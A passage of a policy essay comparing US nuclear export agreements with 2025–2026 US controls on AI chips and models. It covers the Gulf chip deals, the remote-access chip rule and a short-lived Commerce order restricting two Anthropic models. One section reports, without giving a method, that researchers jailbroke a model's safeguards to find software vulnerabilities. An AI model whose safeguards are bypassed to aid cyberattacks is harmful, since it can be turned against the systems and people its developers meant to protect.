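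When critics attacked the fuel shipments in 1975, President Ford told Congress that safeguards would help deter diversion by detecting it. The Wilson Center's *Advance Warning* reports that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told diplomats to stress that the shipments were under IAEA safeguards. This was a reasonable defence of the fuel exports, but safeguards on South Africa's SAFARI-1 reactor did not control what the reactor's scientists did elsewhere. South Africa made the uranium for its bombs in its own enrichment plant, which it justified as part of its energy programme.

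A. J. Roux, the founder of South Africa's nuclear programme, said in late 1976 that the country's progress was due "in large measure" to American training and assistance. He may have been exaggerating to keep American cooperation going, and training at a research reactor does not teach someone to build an enrichment plant. But such a plant would have been much harder to staff without experienced nuclear scientists.

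Pakistan also benefited from American training. Munir Ahmad Khan, who led its Atomic Energy Commission from 1972, had studied at the reactor school that the United States opened at Argonne. Like South Africa's scientists, he learned skills with many civil uses, but Pakistan still needed a way to make bomb material.

It got one through A. Q. Khan, who was no relation. In 1972 he joined the Dutch firm that worked on centrifuges for Urenco. Two years later the firm had him help translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge, which gave him access to designs well beyond what his own job required. After India's 1974 nuclear test he offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975, taking centrifuge designs and information about the companies that made the parts.

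This was theft, so no export agreement applied to it. It also falls outside the statistical studies, which measure official help or power reactors. Kroenig lists France and China, but not the Netherlands, as the suppliers of sensitive assistance to Pakistan. Better security at the Dutch firm would have done more to stop Khan than stricter terms in a supply contract.

Pakistan needed outside help even though it had stolen designs. China gave it enrichment technology and a bomb design, and according to Kroenig, Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was working. Operating centrifuges takes practical experience that is hard to write down. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery has argued that countries without this experience will struggle even if they buy the right equipment. Libya, which bought centrifuge technology and a weapon design from Khan's network, gave up its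 programme without building a bomb.

Export controls also can't stop a country from learning on its own. Scott Kemp, whose research Miller cites, found that most countries that developed centrifuges themselves did so without being detected, and that a country with fairly modest technical skills could do it.

### How competition weakens restraint

A buyer with several possible suppliers can choose the one with the easiest terms. In a 2019 article on the nuclear market, Eliza Gheorghe argued that competition among suppliers helps nuclear technology spread, because buyers can use one seller's offer to get better terms from another. The major powers can counter this by agreeing on limits, but that is harder when they are strategic rivals.

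The country histories fit this argument well. India could turn to France for Tarapur's fuel, but the sellers acted together against South Korea's reprocessing plant.

Miller sees substantial evidence that the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the NPT have limited the dangers of competition. China, for example, reduced its exports of sensitive technology after joining the NPT in 1992 and the suppliers' group in 2004, although it continued nuclear trade with Pakistan.

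Miller was more worried about the declining American share of the market. In 2017 American companies had won export sales for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide. He therefore recommended that the United States stop insisting on the gold standard, since buyers could go to Russia instead. In his view, the United States would have more influence as a supplier and could discourage enrichment through diplomacy and the threat of sanctions.

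This supports part of the case for the Saudi agreement, but the United States also has to be willing to use its influence. It waived sanctions on India and Pakistan when other foreign policy aims seemed more important. Sanctions work badly if the target sees no way to end them. South Africa's leaders thought they would remain under sanctions because of apartheid even if they gave up the bomb.

### The country cases compared

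The last column is a judgement, since most of these outcomes had several causes.

| Country | Main items supplied | Conditions | Outcome | What probably decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India (CIRUS) | Canadian reactor, American heavy water | Peaceful use, left undefined; no inspections | Nuclear test in 1974 | Vague terms with no penalty |
| India (Tarapur) | American reactors and fuel | Safeguards and American consent to reprocessing | No known diversion; fuel cutoff did not stop the weapons programme | Separate weapons facilities and other fuel suppliers |
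| Iran | American research reactor, HEU fuel and training | Safeguards, comprehensive from 1974 | Enrichment to 60 percent | Centrifuge technology from the Khan network |
| Taiwan | Canadian research reactor; American power reactors and fuel | Safeguards; ban on reprocessing from 1976 | Weapons work stopped in 1977 and again in 1988 | Need for American protection and fuel; an informant |
| South Korea | American and Canadian power reactors; planned French reprocessing plant | NPT membership and vetoes over reprocessing | Purchase of the French plant cancelled in 1976 | American alliance, and cooperation between suppliers |
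| Sweden | American heavy water, later enriched fuel | Peaceful use and inspections | No bomb | Dependence on American supply, along with domestic reasons |
| South Africa | American research reactor, fuel and training | Safeguards on supplied items | Built bombs, later dismantled them | Its own enrichment plant; sanctions with no clear way out |
| Pakistan | American training; stolen centrifuge designs; Chinese HEU and bomb design | None on the stolen designs | Nuclear tests in 1998 | Theft, Chinese help and waived sanctions |
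| United Arab Emirates | South Korean reactors using American technology | Gold standard | Four reactors and no enrichment | Strict terms agreed before any reactor was built |
| Saudi Arabia | American reactors and fuel on offer | Possible enrichment; extra inspections at covered sites only | Too early to judge | Not yet known |

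## Conditions on US exports of AI chips and models, 2025 to 2026

Most conditions on American nuclear exports today are in agreements that both governments signed and that Congress had a chance to block. The conditions on AI exports are mostly in regulations, licences and letters from the Commerce Department, and the administration can change these by itself. It changed them often in 2025 and 2026. It dropped a worldwide licensing system two days before companies had to comply, approved sales to the Gulf one by one, and later restricted what data centres abroad could do with chips they already had. For eighteen days it also barred foreigners from using two American AI models.

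### The Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips exported worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and for data-centre operators that accepted security conditions. According to Alper and Nellis of Reuters, it aimed to keep much AI data-centre construction in the United States and to route most foreign purchases through a few American cloud companies. It also added a control on the weights of advanced models. The compliance date for most of the rule was 15 May 2025, according to GAO. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments that the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting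 GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026, so for eighteen months exporters had to deal with a regulation that was still on the books but that officials had promised not to enforce.

### Chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with each buyer separately, and it started in the Gulf. In the week the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, the United States and the UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use five gigawatts of power. G42, an Emirati company with close ties to the state, is building the campus, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt. Saudi Arabia's main buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund.

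In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Microsoft, which runs its own data centres in the UAE, had received licences that September for chips with the combined computing power of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s.

These approvals differ in who controls the chips day to day. Microsoft can refuse a customer or switch off a server in its own data centre. When G42 or Humain owns the chips, the United States relies much more on the buyer's promises and its own ability to check them.

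Saudi Arabia had to give the United States government-to-government assurances to get advanced chips, according to Alper and Nellis, and both Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in the United States. The Commerce Department approved exports to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain on the condition that they meet strict security and reporting requirements.

It has published very little about those requirements, and US law generally keeps licensing information confidential. Outsiders can read when IAEA inspectors may visit a covered Saudi nuclear site, but not whether US officials may enter a Humain data centre, which customers Humain must turn away, or what happens if Humain breaks a promise. The chip terms may be strict, but nobody outside the two governments and the companies can tell.

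The promises to invest in the United States are easier to understand but have little to do with security. A Saudi stake in an American data centre does not stop someone in Riyadh from renting chips to the wrong customer. The stake might make the Saudi government more careful about its relations with Washington, though the chips probably matter more to it.

### Published conditions for sales to China

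BIS has been more open about its terms for China, the country it worries about most. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. The H200 is powerful but not Nvidia's best chip, and American policy still bars sales of the most advanced chips to China.

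Exporters must check their Chinese customers, have the chips tested in the United States before shipping them, and stay under a cap on volume. They must also list the chips' remote users, which matters because the company that owns a chip may not be the one using it.

These terms are specific enough for a lawyer or a member of Congress to criticise, but their strictness may have discouraged the buyer. Alper and Nellis reported in March that national security requirements had delayed the shipments and could lead China not to go ahead.

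### The draft rule of March 2026

On 5 March 2026, Alper and Nellis described a draft of a new worldwide system for chip exports. The conditions would have depended on the size of the order:

| Size of order or installation | Conditions under discussion |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | Possibly a licence, with an exemption if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that prevents linking them into a cluster |
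| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possible visits by US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 chips or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

G42 and Humain, with 35,000 chips each, would have been in the second group. The draft would have extended what the United States had asked of Saudi Arabia to buyers everywhere, including allies that the Biden administration had mostly exempted. The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing how to formalise its Middle East deals and promised not to bring back the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

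Stricter terms for larger orders make technical sense, because a small installation cannot train the largest models unless its owner can link it to others. But the condition for the largest orders mixed security with fundraising. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the draft could help stop chips from being diverted to China. But he thought its global licence requirements were too broad and raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security.

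The draft never became a rule. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the federal regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News, reports that BIS sent the White House a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March. BIS had earlier said the rule was meant to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and create a "more streamlined framework" for the secure use of American AI technology abroad. This was probably the draft Reuters had seen, or a closely related one, because the timing and subject fit. The rule BIS issued in November did not include the tiers or the general requirement for government assurances.

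### The rule of November 2026

The November rule addresses a gap in the earlier controls, under which a company that could not import American chips could often rent them. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

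BIS had required licences since 2023 for sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement still applied. A Chinese company therefore needed a US licence to put advanced chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner without one.

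The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, drew attention to the gap. American officials suspect the company of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

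The rule took effect on 19 November. Its main provision, a worldwide end-use control, requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to certain customers. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

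A chip such as the H200 has a TPP of about 16,000, so roughly 750 of them reach the threshold. Suppose a data-centre company in Japan rents 500 of these chips to Chinese firms. That comes to 8 million TPP, below the threshold. If it rents them another 500 at a second site, and the two sites share work over a network, BIS adds the sites together. The total is then 16 million, and the company's suppliers need a licence.

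Sites that are not linked count separately, so a Chinese firm could still rent a few hundred chips at each of several sites. Chips split up this way would be of limited use for training a large model, because training requires them to exchange data constantly, but more useful for running existing models.

The control also covers later changes in use. A buyer might import chips to serve European banks and two years later offer them to a Chinese AI company. If this takes the data centre over the threshold, the data centre then needs a licence, even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original sale. The usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of American parts does not apply, so an owner cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign server. The nuclear agreements similarly keep American conditions on the material after delivery.

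Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat will do more to deter a company that plans to buy the next generation of chips than one that already has all the chips it wants.

BIS also exempted recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The chips used for these systems can also train other kinds of models, so a data centre relying on the exemption would need to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

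The rule's other main part adds a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. Exports there to companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports them. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption makes it easier for an American cloud company to expand in Malaysia than for a Malaysian one, which was also part of the idea behind the Diffusion Rule.

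BIS restored earlier licence requirements for a longer list of countries that includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so exports there still need its approval. It also made it harder for some chip designers to pass the checks manufacturers must run on them. It threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements or listing of their companies, which would put pressure even on governments that have made no commitments to the United States.

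Companies do most of the daily checking. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule as requiring data centres, foreign chipmakers and exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Ownership is hard to trace when the customer is a new company in Singapore with investors elsewhere, and data centres have a financial reason to ask fewer questions if they could lose customers by asking too many.

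The rule is unusual in that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to BIS (2026), but BIS will still have to interpret and enforce it. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier data centres "contestable", since BIS had long held that remote access was outside its regulations. An operator that relied on that position may now face a dispute over deals it thought were lawful.

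Finally, the rule removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which BIS had never enforced. The March draft had not covered weights. The United States therefore no longer has a dedicated export category for the weights of advanced models, although it has detailed rules for renting out a few hundred chips. Companies that own such models have strong commercial reasons to protect the weights, but they may choose to share them with a foreign customer or partner.

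### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Commerce can still restrict a particular model without a general rule, as it did in June 2026. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released two models with the same technical foundations. It offered Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including limits on help with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. Anthropic warned that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

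According to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way around these safeguards (a jailbreak) and used Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Their report led to the government's order.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The letter also covered "deemed exports", meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so Anthropic's foreign employees lost access as well.

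Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the export order. It could not verify every user's nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

#### The reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter, but he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries could misuse powerful AI systems.

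Anthropic thought the US government had ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 because of a jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others. No tester had found a method that broke them broadly, though the company expected someone eventually would. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

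Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its argument is strong if the facts are right, because blocking one model does little when a foreign intelligence service can get the same help from another. The government's better argument was about the models' general capabilities. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks their reported offensive capabilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, though this does not explain why the order covered users in Britain and Canada.

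Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order had not come through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

#### A licence requirement for one company

The order was an "is informed" letter, a confidential letter in which BIS tells a particular company about a new licence requirement. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the regulation Lutnick cited, section 744.22, concerns military intelligence users from a specific set of countries. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using that regulation to require licences for every foreigner.

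It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything, since its foreign customers never received the weights. BIS had previously said that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they could not download it or receive its code. The November rule on chips avoids part of this problem because its licence requirement applies to the export or transfer of physical chips, and it treats remote access as their end use.

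A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that the government had exceeded its authority. House members asked in a letter whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 18 June 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and none was required, according to S&P Global.

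Foreign customers cared less about the legal details than about losing a service through no fault of their own. When the US cut off fuel for Tarapur, India found another supplier, and a business that depends on an American model now has a reason to keep a second model ready.

#### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", citing "significant progress" in addressing the risks, according to Fortune (2026). More than 100 American companies and institutions, many of them among the country's largest, were to regain access. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It limited access to a small group of partners and gave the government the partners' details. Such a request is harder to challenge in court when there is no published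 order.

Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The new letter said that "a license is no longer required" for either model (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

According to DW, Lutnick wrote that the government had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks and to cooperate with the government. He publicly described the aim as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. These commitments are much vaguer than the terms of a nuclear agreement. Their legal force is uncertain, but Anthropic has a strong reason to keep them because Commerce had shown that it could take the company's best models offline in an evening.

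### Who can inspect, and what Congress can do

| Measure | Legal form | Who can inspect | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Unilateral regulation, with conditions for approved data centres | US officials, at approved data centres | Could overturn it by joint resolution |
| Gulf approvals, 2025 | Licences with conditions, backed by government promises | Not public | No approval needed |
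| H200 sales to China, January 2026 | Licence conditions set by regulation | Testers in the United States, before export | No approval needed for each licence |
| Draft of March 2026 | Proposed regulation, with government assurances | US officials, for large installations | Never reached that stage |
| Anthropic order, 12 June 2026 | Unilateral order to one company | No inspections in the published terms | No approval needed |
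| Anthropic's commitments, 30 June 2026 | Company promises in return for lifting the order | Company cooperates with the government | No approval needed |
| November 2026 rule | Unilateral regulation requiring licences | Companies check customers; US officials check with local help | Can overturn it by joint resolution |

None of these measures is a treaty. The Gulf deals come closest to a nuclear cooperation agreement because the buyer's government also made promises. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, and American officials have no general right to enter a foreign data centre. Inspections therefore depend on what the buyer has agreed to and on the host government, which may care more about the investment than about whether the buyer is complying. When Commerce agents went to check on Megaspeed in June 2025, they went with Singapore's law enforcement agencies.

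Congress has less influence over these exports than over nuclear ones. The Commerce Department could approve the export of 70,000 advanced chips to the Gulf without a congressional review like the 90-day one for nuclear agreements. It also issued the November rule under a 2018 export control law without first asking for public comments.

Congress can overturn a regulation, but the President can veto the attempt, and individual licences and letters are not normally regulations. It can also be unclear whether an announcement counts as one. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 to decide whether the press release abandoning the Diffusion Rule was a rule. If it was, Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

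Several bills would give Congress more control. The House has passed one that would extend export controls to remote access by law, so a later administration could not simply drop the idea. Senators have proposed requiring Commerce to track AI chips and letting Congress review licences for advanced chips going to China. That review would not cover the Gulf approvals, which involve large quantities of chips on terms that are still mostly secret.

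## Which terms of nuclear agreements could apply to AI exports

Researchers have proposed international agreements that would go well beyond current American conditions on AI exports by trading access to chips for safety rules. Most of these proposals borrow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the IAEA. None of the best-known ones copies a 123 agreement, even though a 123 agreement addresses the same problem as a large chip sale, which is how one government can sell another something useful and keep some say over what happens to it. Some of its terms would suit AI at least as well as uranium. The right of return would work badly, and a ban on sensitive activities would first require deciding what counts as "enrichment" in AI.

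### Proposals that borrow from the nuclear system

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect and is largely privately controlled. Hatz answers that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ, because it is also useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

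*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is the proposal closest to Atoms for Peace, at least in name. Under it, the United States and its democratic allies would make three commitments, and most other states could join if they accepted them. Members would hold their most advanced AI systems to common safety standards. They would share the benefits, for example through subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash. They would also stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments, partly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and models.

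The benefits are meant to compensate countries for accepting regulation. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a commentary that supports the plan, argues that suppliers would gain by sharing their best technology because China might otherwise make the offer first. Eisenhower's advisers had the same worry about the Soviet Union in 1955.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" similar to the NPT, whose members may export nuclear material only under safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that complied with the standards of a new international AI agency. A country that fell short could resume buying once it complied. Belfield expects the agreement to take years or decades to build, starting with a registry of advanced chips.

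Two facts about the chip market support the idea. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a buyer cannot stockpile enough to stay competitive for long. But Belfield assumes that AI progress will keep requiring much more computing power, and accepts that the case would be far weaker if training spread over many sites or better algorithms changed that.

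*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research group, proposes a narrower measure that the United States could carry out alone. An exception to US export rules let companies in many countries each import the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence, and smugglers could abuse it by setting up shell companies. Burga would cut the limit to 200 chips in less trusted countries but keep it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features, such as a way to check their location. BIS has since rescinded the rule that contained the exception, but it could build the same incentive into a new rule.

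This is more like American policy on research reactor fuel than like the NPT. Since 1992 reactor owners have been able to buy HEU from the United States only if no less-enriched fuel works, so the safer product is also the easier one to get. The safer fuel has taken decades to develop, and Burga accepts that some of the chip features would need years of research. BIS used this kind of incentive in 2016, when it exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender met a strict encryption standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard.

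The closest equivalent to a 123 agreement in American chip policy may have been a provision of the Diffusion Rule. According to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, it would have let companies in the middle group of countries double their chip imports if their government signed an agreement with the United States.

### Consent to onward transfer

The United States had a say in South Korea's sale of reactors to the UAE because it had the right to approve onward transfers. A similar term in an AI agreement would require buyers to get approval before reselling chips or moving them abroad. Renting matters as much as resale, because a customer can use a chip without taking delivery of it. The November rule already requires licences for some large rentals to Chinese companies.

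A busy data centre may take on thousands of customers a year, too many for American officials to approve individually. The United States solved a smaller version of this problem by giving Japan 30 years' advance consent to ship used fuel to Europe. An AI agreement could give advance consent for ordinary customers and require approval only for those who rent enough capacity to train a large model or whose owners are in certain countries.

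Nuclear agreements also cover what the buyer makes with the exports, such as plutonium from an American reactor. The AI counterpart is a model trained on American chips. A workable clause would cover only models above some level of capability, because no buyer would accept an American veto over every model, including those for translation and weather forecasting. The clause would require the buyer to guard the weights and get American consent before passing them on. Even this would be hard to negotiate, because it would stop a partner from publishing its best model, while the United States has no dedicated export control on the weights of American models.

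### What would count as AI's enrichment?

The UAE and Taiwan gave up enrichment and reprocessing altogether. Writers on AI disagree about what the equivalent would be. O'Keefe compares chips to highly enriched uranium, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium, with chips as the scarce input. Physically, chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, since their owner can reuse them for different purposes.

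Enrichment and reprocessing get special treatment because they bring a country close to a bomb and because most countries with reactors can buy fuel instead. By those two tests, three AI activities are worth considering:

| Activity | How it could lead to harm | Can most buyers do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training very large models | Creates new models that may have dangerous abilities | Yes, if they can rely on other people's models |
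| Holding the weights of advanced models | Lets the holder remove safeguards and run the model unobserved | Yes, if they have dependable access over the internet |
| Making advanced chips | Ends dependence on foreign suppliers, and with it their leverage | Yes; very few countries make them |

Holding model weights is more like storing highly enriched uranium than like enriching uranium, so storage and security rules suit it better than a ban. Chipmaking requires so much money and imported machinery that few partner countries could attempt it soon. Very large training runs are therefore the best candidate for a clause like the one on enrichment.

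The clause would need a threshold. Belfield reports that governments had settled on 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the point at which a training run deserves extra scrutiny. A chip with a top speed of 1,000 trillion operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed, performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day, so 35,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 83 days. The Commerce Department has approved 35,000 newer, faster chips for G42 and the same number for Humain, so each company could cross the threshold within a few months of installing them. Belfield expects the threshold to rise as models grow, so a fixed number in a 30-year agreement would soon be useless. An annex that both governments update every year or two would be a better place for the number.

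A limit on training would also miss some dangerous uses. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment analysis judged that exporting tens of thousands of chips over two or three years was a manageable risk if the main aim was to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States, but warned that this many chips would be enough for nuclear weapons modelling and sophisticated intelligence analysis. An agreement would therefore need a separate clause on forbidden uses. The ban on all military use in nuclear agreements is probably too broad to copy, since American allies will want AI for their own armed forces.

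Buyers would object that training has far more civil uses than enrichment does, and that a country that gives it up may remain a customer forever. This is a good argument against a total ban on training, but a weaker one against a ban only above a high threshold, because a partner could still train smaller models and adapt existing ones, which covers most of what a hospital or ministry needs. Countries without plans to train leading models would also find the promise much easier to make. The UAE renounced enrichment before it had any reactors, but Gulf officials already hoped that G42 and Humain would use American chips to train models that compete with the best, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

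### Security standards

Nuclear agreements require the buyer to guard its material, but most of them gave the United States no right to check that it did. In 2010, however, the United States and India agreed on procedures that let American officials inspect the physical protection at two planned reprocessing plants (Kerr and Nikitin).

For AI, theft over a network is a bigger worry than a break-in. Belfield suggests building on five security levels from the research organisation RAND. The highest level would protect model weights against the most capable governments. Belfield says that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, which is probably enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

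A buyer could fairly ask why it should meet a standard that American companies do not. American officials faced the same problem over nuclear inspections. The best answer is to apply the same standard at home, which O'Keefe's first commitment already implies. Doing so would also remove the suspicion that security rules are meant to favour American data centres. As with HEU, the United States should ask before delivery for any right to visit foreign sites.

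### Taking exports back

Chips are easier to remove than a reactor core, but a hostile government could still refuse to hand them over. The United States might also have to pay for what it took back, as it would have under the 1978 draft agreement with Iran. Burga's figures imply a price of $25,000 a chip, so 35,000 chips would cost $875 million new.

Weights are harder to take back, because a buyer can return one copy and keep another, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. O'Keefe warns that badly designed benefit-sharing could let a country leave the agreement and keep both the chips and the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds a similar weakness in shared export controls, which are difficult to make robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

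One substitute would be a chip that slows down unless its owner regularly renews a licence. The supplier could then take away most of the chip's value without entering the country. Buyers have reason to dislike this, since it would let a foreign government, or a hacker who stole the keys, cripple their data centres. They would be more willing to accept it with strict limits on when the supplier may refuse renewal, a notice period, and the easier export terms that Burga offers for secure chips. Burga would still not send such chips to China or Russia, because a determined government might get around the security features.

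The more practical penalty is to withhold the next generation of chips. This resembles the cutoff in American nuclear law, but the threat is stronger for chips because they become outdated faster than reactors. It works only on a buyer that wants to stay near the frontier, since a government that only wants to keep running a dangerous model it already has could do so with old chips.

### Sites the United States did not supply

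India followed the rules at Tarapur while making plutonium elsewhere. Comprehensive safeguards addressed this problem, and a promise like the UAE's goes further. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) describes commitments that apply to all of a partner's nuclear material and facilities, including those unrelated to American supply.

The AI version would cover every large data centre in the country, whoever made its chips. Otherwise a company could use American chips for approved customers, which would free its Chinese chips for the work Washington wanted to prevent. Critics of the 2008 agreement with India made the same argument about imported uranium.

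Many governments would reject American rules for data centres that contain no American technology, as India rejected inspections of its own plants. There are also far more data centres than nuclear sites, but a high threshold would limit the rules to the very few that can train the largest models. The governments' objection is harder to answer, and the United States would probably have to offer something that licences now lack, such as a dependable right to buy more chips. This term also requires the buyer's government to sign, because a company such as G42 cannot make promises about a competitor's data centres.

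### Equal terms for neighbours

The UAE's nuclear agreement lets it ask for new terms if a neighbour gets a better deal. For chips, the UAE itself got better terms than its neighbours when a rule of 14 July 2026 moved it into the same export category as longstanding NATO allies and lifted the restrictions on its purchases of advanced chips. Just Security reports that the rule freed G42 from the security conditions on its earlier shipments, and that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return. Emirati officials reportedly promised that American investors would own most of G42.

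It is unclear how much of this survived the November rule, which restored licence requirements for several groups of countries. According to Morrison Foerster, one of these is a group that the UAE left in July. Unless BIS has moved the UAE back, Saudi Arabia needs a licence for chips that the UAE can buy without one. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment as the UAE.

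An equal-terms clause would give American officials a reason to refuse concessions, because any concession to one buyer would extend to several. Countries also differ in how likely they are to leak chips, and a clause that ignored this would be too strict for careful buyers or too lenient for careless ones. Published criteria would avoid this problem by offering the terms set for each security standard to any country that met it and controlled resale. American negotiators would lose some freedom to reward political friends, which may be why they have preferred separate deals.

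### Review by Congress

The nearest AI counterpart to the 90-day review of nuclear agreements is the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would let Congress review sales of chips such as the H200 to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*, the bill would cancel existing licences, block new ones until the administration submitted a national security strategy, and then give Congress 30 days to review each approval.

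Reviewing individual licences would be slow, and chips lose value while they wait. Nuclear law avoids this delay because Congress reviews the general agreement once and regulators then handle most of the exports. A chip agreement with a large buyer could work the same way. It should also expire much sooner than most of the nuclear agreements that Kerr and Nikitin list, which run for 30 years. Any chip covered by an agreement signed today would be worthless by then.

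Review forces the administration to publish an agreement's text and an assessment of its risks, and outsiders have neither for the Gulf chip deals. But review does not guarantee strict terms, as the Saudi nuclear agreement showed when it survived by one vote.

### Renting out models, and the old fuel leases

Under the early Atoms for Peace programme, the United States leased fuel for research reactors and required its return after use. A company that offers a model over the internet has even more control, because the weights never leave its servers. It can also see who its customers are.

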